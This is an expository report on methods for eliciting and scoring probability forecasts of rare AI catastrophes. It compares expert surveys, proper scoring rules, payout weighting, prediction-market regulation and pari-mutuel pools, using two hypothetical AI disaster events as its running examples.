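# Eliciting forecasts of rare catastrophic AI outcomes: pools, contracts, markets and scoring methods compared

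## Rare catastrophic AI outcomes and the ways to ask about them

Forecasting a rare catastrophe means estimating the probability of a disaster that will most likely not happen. Governments, AI companies and funders want such estimates for AI because some of the harms people fear, up to human extinction, are so large that even a small chance of them can decide a policy. They can run surveys and forecasting tournaments, or set up bets and markets in which forecasters win or lose money depending on what happens. These methods have a long history with elections and sport, where the outcome is known soon and the winners can be paid. Questions about AI catastrophes often take much longer to settle, and the catastrophe itself could leave nobody to pay the winners.

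Event A is a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 100,000 people before 2036, and Event B is human extinction caused by AI before 2036. Most of the world would survive Event A, and investigators could count the dead and, with more dispute, trace the cause. After Event B, nobody would be left to confirm what happened or to be paid for predicting it.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Event A has never happened, but the record covers very few years. Suppose AI of the relevant kind has existed for ten years. Even with an annual risk of 26%, ten years without the event would have about a one in twenty chance, so the record rules out very little. This calculation also assumes that AI in 2035 will be about as dangerous as AI was in 2020, which is a large part of what people disagree about. For Event B, the count of zero is little or no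 evidence, because a species can only check its record if it has not gone extinct.

The other usual resource is a forecaster's track record, especially their calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help you predict whether it will rain tomorrow. Calibration is also hard to check at very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by only about two and a half to one. Reaching fifteen to one would take around 300 such questions, again with no disasters, and far fewer than 300 questions about disasters on the scale of Event A have been settled.

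The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a partial check on whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to rare catastrophes. Its 169 participants, who included domain experts and superforecasters (people whom earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate on short-run events), forecast both near-term developments and long-run threats to humanity. After 38 of the short-run questions had come due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Selecting the best short-run forecasters therefore does not favor any particular view on extinction.

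### How far apart the estimates are

The tournament is also the best historical record of the disagreement, though its forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The table compares its medians with newer ones from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The tournament medians come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The LEAP medians come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers given between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The tournament and LEAP both define "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament's definition of "extinction" included any fall of the population below 5,000.

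| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe if AI progress is slow, experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

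The two 2022 groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight. The factor was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 200 for extinction by 2030, so relative disagreement was greatest at short horizons, where Events A and B lie. The expert group had only about 30 people. The 2026 forecasts depend on a scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under the rapid scenario as under the slow one, and their estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high.

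None of these rows covers Event A. The nearest LEAP question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave such an event, if it happened at all, an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a rough estimate of 31% by 2035. That harm could be two thousand times smaller than Event A, and the harm in the catastrophe rows is thousands of times larger than Event A.

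Biological risk is a somewhat closer comparison. A Forecasting Research Institute memo on biological risk from AI gives a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for the baseline risk of a large human-caused epidemic, and 1.5% a year if language models gained certain capabilities. Over ten years those rates compound to roughly 3% and 14%, though some of that risk has nothing to do with AI.

The most prominent recent estimate for Event B comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he backed the public warning of a colleague who had just resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him putting the chance that AI could kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". That is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 2022 median for the whole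 period to 2050. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. He gave the estimate in a personal statement on social media, where it was not scored and he was not paid for accuracy. It is the only estimate here that covers nearly the same outcome and period as Event B. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that within days, odds of 10%, 20% and higher had gone from a debate among specialists to a concern for lawmakers and investors.

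Further discussion has not closed the gap. The tournament's participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially moved the other. A follow-up brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group put an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the best short-term question the group found would close only about one percentage point of that gap (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He also said of the numbers themselves that "we don't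 know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

### Prices, scores and combined forecasts

A market elicits a probability by letting people trade on an event. A winner-take-all contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on Event A sells for 2 cents. Someone who thinks the event is 5% likely expects 5 cents back for every 2 cents spent, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 0.5% likely sells, which pushes the price down. When buying and selling balance, observers read the price as a probability, here 2%. This reading assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the trader after the disaster as without it, which is doubtful for Event A and false for Event B.

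A sponsor who wants one person's probability can do without trading and pay by formula. Write *p* for what the forecaster believes, *q* for what they report, and let *X* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard formulas, with higher scores better, are:

- Brier score: −(*X* − *q*)²
- Log score: log *q* if the event happens, log(1 − *q*) if it does not (natural logarithms)

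The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the highest score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected Brier score is −*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest at *q* = *p*. The expected log score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive below *p* and negative above it, so this score also peaks at *q* = *p*.

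The proof shows that lying lowers a forecaster's expected payment, but not by how much, which matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 minus $100 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes 1% but lazily reports zero loses one cent on average. With a log score on the same scale, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% costs about $1.41 on average, a far stronger incentive for accuracy. But the sponsor must then be able to charge that forecaster $691 if the event happens, and a forecaster who reports zero would owe an infinite sum. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) notes that the Brier score penalises small errors equally across the whole range, while the log score penalises them most near 0 and 1.

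MacKay also gives a rule designed for events such as earthquakes. The forecaster receives 1 − *q* whatever happens, plus log *q* (a deduction, since it is negative) if the earthquake comes. This rule is also proper, because the slope of the expected score is *p*/*q* − 1, which is zero at *q* = *p*. False alarms carry a small penalty. Someone who raises a one-in-a-million forecast to one in ten forfeits almost a tenth of the usual fee. The rule fails for Event B because nobody would ever collect the deduction, so a forecaster would be paid most for reporting zero.

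Even if every payment is made, a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only when the reward rises in proportion to the score. With a single prize for the top score, people exaggerate to stand out, or report more cautious probabilities than they believe to protect a lead, as MacKay admits doing in his department's football tournament. If the contest covers a single event with a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% has a 99% chance of beating a rival who says 1%.

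All of this concerns elicitation, which means getting people to state what they believe, usually by rewarding accuracy. Aggregation means combining several forecasts into one. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts how IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to work on both from 2011 to 2015. Suppose three people honestly report 0.1%, 0.2% and 10% for Event A. Elicitation has succeeded, but the median is 0.2% and the mean is 3.4%, seventeen times higher, and whoever combines the forecasts has to choose between them. Some combining nearly always helps, since under the Brier or log score an averaged forecast does at least as well as its members do on average. A market does both, because people report their beliefs by trading and the price combines those reports.

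### The mechanisms and what they have to achieve

The mechanisms on offer differ mainly in what triggers a payment.

| Mechanism | What it pays on |
|---|---|
| Pari-mutuel pool | The outcome: those who backed it share all the stakes, less a fee |
| Winner-take-all contract | Whether the event happens |
| Spread contract | Whether a quantity, such as a death toll, ends above a cutoff that trading has set |
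| Threshold ladder | Each of several rising thresholds that the quantity passes |
| Scoring-rule market | How much a trade improved the market's forecast, given the outcome |
| Direct poll | Often nothing or a flat fee; sometimes a proper score after the outcome |
| Prepaid bet | Cash now to the person who expects disaster, who repays more if it does not come |
| Refuge ticket | A place in a disaster shelter on a given date; holders can resell it |
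| Reciprocal scoring | Closeness to the median forecast of a separate, skilled group |
| Self-resolving market | The market's own final forecast |
| Conditional market | The outcome if a stated condition occurs; otherwise a refund |

To be useful for Event A or Event B, a mechanism has to elicit honest reports between about 0.1% and 1%. For an event that kills 100,000 people, that range spans 100 to 1,000 expected deaths. People are bad at judging probabilities this small. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. A method that doesn't remove such effects can produce almost any answer its designer wants.

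The reward also has to be worth the work. One tournament participant, commenting under the same announcement, reported finding a note that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. The one-cent penalty for lazily writing zero is too small to motivate that much work. Long waits make the problem worse, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy among the reasons why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

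Forecasters must also receive the payment while they can still use it. For Event A, that depends on whether the operator, the banks and the forecaster can still function after the disaster. For Event B, a payment after the event is worthless, so the forecaster's incentive must come beforehand or depend on something other than the outcome.

Last, decision-makers need to be able to interpret the result. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argues for publishing explicit probabilities because policy debates already rest on unstated ones, and people can only say how far they disagree once they have numbers to compare. Even a plain survey can present its results misleadingly. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it gave the probability of each AI progress scenario, when the figures should have been described as the probability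 that each scenario would best match reality. The institute agreed to correct this. Market results can need more interpretation. A spread contract yields a number of deaths, and a refuge ticket yields a dollar price for a place in a shelter. Converting either into a probability requires assumptions, so the answer depends on those as well as on the traders' beliefs.

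## Writing the question and checking whether a correct forecast can be paid

Before choosing a mechanism, a sponsor should determine how payment would work under each answer. Suppose a forecaster gave Event A a 5% chance when most others gave it 0.1%. If the disaster happens in 2031, the sponsor has to know whether the operator could still pay, whether the forecaster could still use the money, and whether people would agree that AI was to blame. If it doesn't happen, which is far more likely, the sponsor has to know when the payment would come and how much the result would reveal about whether 5% was a sensible forecast.

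A question can fail in four ways, and Events A and B fail differently.

| Failure | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster destroys the payout or the payee | Unlikely for most forecasters, unless it hits the banks or the operator | Certain |
| Payment comes very late | "No" pays in 2036, while "yes" may pay years earlier | "No" pays in 2036, and "yes" never pays |
| Nobody can adjudicate | A serious risk: investigators can count the dead but may disagree about AI's part | Nobody survives to rule "yes" |
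| The question settles "no" and teaches little | Very likely | The only result anyone can ever see |

Forecasters would probably survive Event A, since 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000. The operator's ability to pay is a bigger worry, because a cyberattack that caused the deaths might also take down the payment system. Event A also has no upper limit on deaths, so part of its probability comes from much worse disasters, after which prize money would mean little.

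Late payment weakens the incentive to forecast accurately, whichever way the question settles. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar due in nine years is worth 64 cents today, and a dollar due in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents. If both answers pay equally late, forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, because the delay shrinks every possible reward by the same factor. They have a reason to misreport when one answer pays sooner than the other, or pays when money is worth more to them.

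If Event A resolved "no", a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% would also get nearly the same score. With a log score scaled to $100, the one who said 0.1% would earn only about 90 cents more. Sponsors can reward something other than the outcome, but those methods also have problems.

### The payout weight

The payout weight, λ, puts lost payments and early payments on a single scale. It is the value to a forecaster of a dollar paid if the event happens, relative to a dollar paid if it does not. As before, *p* is what the forecaster believes and *q* is what they report. Under the log score, the forecaster chooses *q* to maximise

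(1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*) + λ*p* log *q*

The slope of this expression in *q* is λ*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = λ × *p*/(1 − *p*)

So the forecaster reports odds equal to λ times the odds they believe. For Event B, λ is zero, so the term for the disaster vanishes and the remaining term is highest at *q* = 0. A sceptic who puts the probability at one in a million and someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would both earn the most by reporting zero.

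The next table shows what the formula gives for a forecaster who believes 1%.

| Situation | λ | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can collect after the event | 0 | 0% |
| One chance in ten that the payment arrives and is usable | 0.1 | 0.10% |
| A dollar is worth the same either way | 1 | 1% |
| "Yes" pays in year 2 and "no" in year 10, discounted at 5% a year | 1.48 | 1.47% |
| The disaster halves the forecaster's income | 2 | 1.98% |

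The last row assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. After a survivable disaster, money can be scarce and a payout can be worth more than usual. People tend to forget this case because they think disasters make prizes worthless. An employee of an AI company whose savings are mostly in its shares might lose nearly all of them after Event A, and so has a reason to overstate the risk as a form of insurance.

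Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help. Divide the weighted expected score by λ*p* + 1 − *p*, and the result is the ordinary expected score of someone who believes λ*p*/(λ*p* + 1 − *p*). Any proper rule makes that person report that number, so the Brier score produces the same distortion as the log score. A winner-take-all contract does too. If a trader who buys at price *c* gains 1 − *c* on "yes" and loses *c* on "no", they break even when *c* equals the distorted probability. (This leaves out the interest lost on money locked in the contract.)

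Reported odds are the product of λ and the believed odds, so a sponsor who doesn't know λ can't recover the belief. A report of about 0.1% could come from someone who believes 1% and has a λ of 0.1, or from someone who believes 0.03% and has a λ of 3, and collecting more reports would not distinguish them. The sponsor has to make λ close to 1 by design or estimate it from other evidence, such as what forecasters would pay today for a dollar delivered after the disaster.

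### Early payment and the evidence from Metaculus

Even a disaster that left the forecaster's finances untouched would push λ above 1 if "yes" paid sooner than "no". The table's example puts the disaster early, in year 2, so "yes" pays eight years before "no". At a discount rate of 5% a year, that makes the money worth 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, times as much. If the disaster were equally likely at any time over the ten years and "yes" paid at once, λ would average about 1.29. A more impatient forecaster, who discounts at 20% a year, would report 4.2% in the year-2 case while believing the chance is 1%.

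Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out this incentive and then looked for it in real forecasts. In their example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three series, so she can win the series in the second game, but Bob can win it only in the third. An impatient forecaster who is scored as soon as the series ends gets the score early only if Alice wins, so they do best by overstating her chances. The paper's formula for squared error is a special case of the odds formula above. Hoga and Lehmann also prove a version for forecasts of when an event will happen. For every date, an impatient forecaster's best report gives a probability that the event has already happened that is at least as high as the one they believe. An infinitely impatient forecaster does best by putting all the probability on the first moment at which the event is possible.

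Hoga and Lehmann hand-sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online platform that awards reputation points according to the logarithmic error of each forecast, as soon as moderators settle the question. In 775 questions the settlement date was fixed in advance, as with an election. In 798, only a "yes" could come early, as with whether Ukraine would sever Russia's land bridge to Crimea before 2024. They compared the calibration of 202 active forecasters on these two kinds of question. When the forecasters said 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and open-dated events 17.1% of the time. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster only with themselves and when they reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics. For events that happen 30% of the time, their fitted model implies an average forecast of 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if it is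 open. For events that happen 70% of the time, the averages are about 70% and 79%.

The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but discounting alone would have to be implausibly strong to explain its size. Moving from 32.9% to 36.4% multiplies the odds by 1.17. The average forecast in the data looked 227 days ahead. Even if every "yes" saved that entire wait, forecasters would need a discount rate of about 28% a year to produce this shift, and more than 100% to produce the gap at 70%. Forecasters may be that impatient for points, but a tendency to expect change too soon would produce the same gap.

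Hoga and Lehmann reply that on the few questions asking whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low instead of too high. This is evidence against a habit of favouring whatever outcome the question names, but not against a tendency to expect change too soon, which would also lead forecasters to underrate the chance that nothing changes. The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. At a frequency of 10%, the fitted forecasts for the two kinds of question are about 14% and 15%, which are already hard to tell apart.

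Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to score and pay every question on a fixed date. The sponsor could instead raise later rewards to offset discounting or correct the forecasts afterwards, but both require knowing how impatient the forecasters are. Paying nothing removes the formal incentive but leaves the reputational one. For Event A, if a disaster happened in 2028, someone who foresaw it would wait until 2036 for the money. The fixed date removes the timing bias, but it relies on the operator staying solvent for eight years after the disaster.

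Reputation has a payout weight too, so unpaid surveys have the same problem. A commentator who warned of Event A would be famous within a week of it, but someone who said 0.1% will never be dramatically proved right. Hoga and Lehmann also suggest that experts overstate risks to protect themselves, because people blame them more for missing a disaster than for a false alarm. But they also cite evidence that people dislike lying even when they would gain from it, so actual reports should fall somewhere between the honest number and the one the formula gives. Nobody could blame an expert for failing to predict Event B, human extinction, but experts can gain or lose a lot of standing now by talking about it.

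### Cause, threshold, deadline, adjudicator, voiding

"An AI-caused disaster that kills at least 100,000 people before 2036" is fine as a label for Event A, but not as a question that has to settle. A usable version might read:

> Will an event, or a connected series of events, that begins before 1 January 2036 (UTC) kill at least 100,000 people within twelve months of its start? And will at least three of five named panelists conclude, by 31 December 2037, that the deaths would probably not have occurred without the actions or assistance of an AI system?

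Each clause of the question decides a case that the label leaves open. The cause clause covers both a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help and a system that acts against its operators' wishes. A sponsor who cares only about loss of control would need a narrower test and should expect a much lower forecast. "Connected series" excludes separate accidents that add up slowly. Without it, software that caused 10,000 road deaths a year would reach the threshold in a decade. The twelve-month window determines which deaths count, but the panel would still need a rule for choosing between confirmed deaths and estimates of excess mortality, which can differ by far more than the margin by which an event passes or misses the threshold. The deadline applies to the start of the event, because an outbreak in November 2035 might not pass 100,000 deaths until the following spring.

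Adjudication errors matter more for rare events than for common ones. Suppose the true probability of Event A is 1%, and the panel would recognise it 70% of the time. Suppose also that an unrelated pandemic has a 20% chance of killing more than 100,000 people by the deadline, and that the panel would wrongly blame AI for one such pandemic in fifty. The real event then adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a "yes", and the mistakes add 0.4. A forecaster who honestly predicts how the question will settle should report about 1.1%. This is close to the true probability because the missed cases and false alarms happen to nearly cancel, but more than a third of it comes from pandemics unrelated to AI. Requiring stronger proof would reduce false alarms but also miss more real cases. Asking separately for the chance of any disaster of that size, and for the chance that the panel would blame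 AI if one occurred, would at least show where forecasters disagree.

Voiding rules can introduce an unintended payout weight. Many operators cancel a question and refund the stakes if they can't determine the answer. For Event A, this is only likely to happen after a disaster, because a decade without one is easy to adjudicate. If 40% of genuine cases ended in a refund, λ would fall to 0.6, and a forecaster who believed the probability was 1% would report about 0.6%. The operator should instead make the panel vote and accept its majority, however uncertain the members are. It should also name a replacement for each panelist and for itself, since the disaster might remove either.

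A panel that settles a question is useful, but asking forecasters to predict the panel can change the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey made this mistake with its scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The report first presented the experts' average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as the probability that the scenario would come about, while a footnote described a slightly different question about the chance that panelists would choose it. The institute had agreed to use a corrected description, the chance that each scenario would be the best match, but that did not fit the question either. After critics pointed this out, the institute rewrote the passages to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

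The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 15% to call it rapid if it doesn't. Under squared-error scoring, which the survey used, their best answer is the expected share, 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%. If they thought rapid progress was only 1% likely, their best answer would still be 15.65%. For an event as rare as Event A, a question of this form would mostly measure how often forecasters expect the panel to be wrong.

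The institute asked it that way because it wanted an item it could score in 2030, and because Ezra Karger argued that predicting the group separates one stubborn expert's opinion from what the experts will say as a whole. But the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question. Others probably answered the simpler question too, so nobody knows what mixture of questions the 23% reflects. The institute could have avoided this by first asking for the plain probability, without scoring it, and then asking for a forecast of the panel's vote as a separate item.

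### Bets that pay out when people die

One objection to disaster contracts is that they could give someone a reason to cause the disaster. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the relevant US law, said in 2010 that it was meant to stop markets in which citizens could "profit from devastating events". Her remark is cited in a rule proposed in June by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), which regulates US derivatives exchanges. Representative Mike Levin says people have already bet over half a billion dollars on the timing of US strikes on Iran (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

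For Event A, there is little reason to worry that someone would kill people to win a bet. At a price of 2 cents, $10,000 would buy contracts that pay $500,000, but only if enough people would sell at that price, and in a thin market they would not. Anyone able to kill 100,000 people could make far more by betting on a stock market crash, in a market big enough to hide the trade. Event B offers no such motive, because nobody could collect. A more realistic problem, as the Iran bets suggest, is that officials who know or control the timing of an event can trade on it. A contract with a low threshold may also let one insider easily tip the result. These are reasons to keep stakes small, identify traders, and avoid contracts on minor AI incidents that a single employee could cause or cover up.

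Whether a forecaster profits from the disaster also depends on the mechanism. Under a log score, anyone who reports less than 50% receives more if the disaster does not happen. On the $100 scale, a forecaster who says 1% loses about $1 if it does not happen and $461 if it does. By contrast, someone who buys a winner-take-all contract on the disaster, or competes for a prize by giving the highest forecast, profits if it happens.

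US law reflects the objection more than the replies. The Commodity Exchange Act, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, lets the CFTC block an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the CFTC has added by rule. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the CFTC proposed in May 2024 to ban every contract in these categories, withdrew that proposal in February 2026, and approved a case-by-case test on 4 December 2026.

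A contract now falls under the rule only if its settlement depends on an event within a listed activity. In the June proposal's example, a contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, while a contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the final rule bans nothing automatically, but the Commission expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It must open a review within ten days of listing and decide within 90 days, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If it issues no order, trading can continue. The Commission weighs a contract's value for hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation, misuse of confidential information and disputed settlement. The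 rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register.

Event A seems likely to fall under the June proposal, which would treat a neutrally worded contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of those could trigger a "yes", unless its terms clearly excluded them. An AI disaster could come about through a terrorist's engineered virus, a war fought with autonomous weapons, or a politically motivated cyberattack, which the CFTC counts as terrorism. If the Commission reads its final rule the same way, an exchange would have to exclude all of these. The remaining contract would cover only accidents and AI systems acting by themselves. It might be legal, and it might suit a sponsor who cares only about loss of control, but its price would be a poor guide to the probability of Event A as a whole. The adjudicator would also have to separate an accident from an attack,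 which could be harder than deciding whether AI was involved.

Congress may go further. The Office of Rep. Mike Levin's *Rep. Levin & Sen. Schiff Introduce New Bicameral Legislation* (2026) announced the DEATH BETS Act in March. The Act would bar exchanges from offering contracts that mention or have any connection to war, terrorism, assassination or the death of a particular person. That is much broader than the Commission's settlement test, and even the oil contract could be barred.

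Academic markets generally have more freedom, but not on this subject. The Commission's staff has let PredictIt, a small non-profit market, operate since 2014 with limits on how much each trader can risk, but the permission excludes questions involving war, terrorism or assassination. The rule applies to contracts that exchanges list for trading, so it does not cover a sponsor that pays a panel of forecasters from its own budget and takes no stakes from them. Paying a panel this way is the simplest legal route for a question like Event A in the United States.

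## Pari-mutuel pools

A pari-mutuel pool is the betting system used in horse racing. People stake money on one of several outcomes, only one of which can happen. When betting closes, the operator keeps a percentage of the total stakes, called the takeout, and divides the rest among the people who backed the actual outcome, in proportion to their stakes. Pennock (2004), in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, gives an example with $800 on outcome A and $200 on outcome B. If A happens and there is no fee, each dollar on A returns $1.25. He puts the usual takeout at American racetracks at about 20%, and with that fee the people who bet on A would only get their stakes back.

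If the takeout is *t* and an outcome's share of the pool is *s*, each dollar bet on that outcome returns (1 − *t*)/*s* if it happens. Without a takeout, someone who believes the outcome has probability *p* expects *p*/*s* back per dollar, which is more than a dollar if *p* is above *s* and less if it is below. Observers therefore read *s* as the pool's probability for the outcome.

### Whose probability the share is

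Eisenberg and Gale (1959) proved in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* that the bettors' beliefs and budgets determine exactly one set of consistent final odds. They described those odds as, in some sense, a consensus of the bettors' own odds, weighted by the amounts they bet.

How closely this consensus matches the average belief depends on how people bet. Cautious bettors might split their whole budget in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who thinks Event A is 1% likely would put 1% of the money on "yes" and 99% on "no". Without a takeout, this split maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. If everyone bets this way, the "yes" share is exactly the average belief, weighted by wealth. But bettors who want the highest expected profit put everything on whichever side looks underpriced to them.

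Suppose 100 people have $1,000 each. Ninety-five think Event A is 0.1% likely and five think it is 10% likely, so the average belief is 0.6%. If they all bet to maximize expected profit, the five put their combined $5,000 on "yes" and the others put their combined $95,000 on "no". The "yes" share of the pool is then 5%, more than eight times the average belief. Nobody wants to switch, because the 95 think 5% is too high and the five think it is too low. The share would still be 5% if the five thought Event A was 50% likely, because it depends mostly on how much money the worried people have and very little on how worried they are.

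Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, compared the average belief with the betting equilibrium more generally. In several plausible situations, they too found that bettors put too much on longshots and too little on favourites.

### The takeout hides small probabilities

Suppose a pool on Event A holds $100,000, of which $2,000 is on "yes", and the takeout is 2%. If Event A happens, the "yes" bettors share $98,000, or $49 for every dollar they staked. If it doesn't, the "no" bettors share $98,000, which is exactly what they staked, so even someone certain that Event A will not happen has no financial reason to bet against it.

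In general, a bettor who believes *p* expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*) back for each dollar on "no". This is more than a dollar only if

*s* > 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

A dollar on "yes" has a positive expected profit only if *s* < *p*(1 − *t*). Between those two thresholds the bettor does best to stay out. With a 2% takeout, and stakes too small to move the odds, the thresholds are:

| Belief about Event A | Bets "yes" if the share is below | Bets "no" if the share is above |
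|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0098% | 2.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.098% | 2.10% |
| 1% | 0.98% | 2.98% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The beliefs in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 100, but neither person would bet at a 2% share. Two people can both expect to profit from opposite sides of the pool only if their beliefs differ by more than *t*/(1 − *t*), which is about two percentage points here and 25 points at a racetrack's 20% takeout. Forecasters at 0.1% and 2% therefore couldn't both expect to profit from betting against each other, although their beliefs differ by a factor of twenty. The whole range that matters for Event A, from 0.1% to 1%, is below the fee.

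Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, assume that people bet partly because they enjoy it. In their model, nobody bets if that enjoyment is worth no more than the takeout. In financial pools, people bet to hedge instead. An insurer exposed to Event A might accept poor odds on "yes", but the share of the pool on "yes" would then partly reflect how much the insurer values a payout if Event A happens.

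Late payment makes the problem much worse. If the pool pays out after nine years, discounting at 5% a year raises the effective takeout from 2% to about 37%, unless the operator invests the stakes and passes on the interest.

Charging the fee on winnings instead of on the whole pool would remove most of the floor. A correct "no" bet would then always make some profit, and with a 2% fee, someone who puts the probability of disaster at 0.1% would bet "no" whenever the "yes" share was above about 0.102%. But in the $100,000 pool, the operator would collect only $40 if there were no disaster, instead of $2,000. Bettors would also earn little, since $1,000 on "no" at a "yes" share of 1% would make about $10 over the whole period, apart from interest.

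### Late bets and the longshot bias

A dollar bet on the winning outcome pays the same whether it was placed on the first day or the last. Pennock points out that bettors have reason to wait, because new information may arrive and the final odds are unknown until betting closes. Bettors also can't sell a position early to lock in a gain. At racetracks, a large part of the money arrives in the last seconds. Informed bettors therefore place their final bets at nearly the same time, without seeing each other's.

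A pool on Event A that stayed open until December 2035 would probably reveal little until shortly before it closed. A sponsor could close it at the end of 2027, but would then learn bettors' opinions at only one date and would have to hold the stakes for eight more years. Repeated pools could track changing opinion, but Pennock points out that each would have fewer bettors, and that people would still wait until the end of each one to bet. He suggests closing at a random time.

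Simultaneous betting can also produce the longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes attract too much money. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, each bettor has some private information, and a bet reveals part of it. Unexpectedly heavy betting on an outcome is therefore evidence in its favour. Bettors would respond by betting more on it, but betting has already closed, which leaves too little of the pool on the favourite and too much on the longshot.

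With few bettors or poor information, the bias can go the other way. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, each bettor picks the right one two times in three, and outcome 1 ends up with one more bet than outcome 2. The other bets cancel out, and the extra one makes outcome 1 twice as likely as outcome 2, so its probability is 67% however many people bet. Its share of the pool is 100% with one bettor, which is too high, and 67% with three, which is right. With more bettors the share is too low, at 60% with five and 50.5% with 101. Lotteries are an extreme case of the reverse bias, because popular numbers pay less but are no more likely to win.

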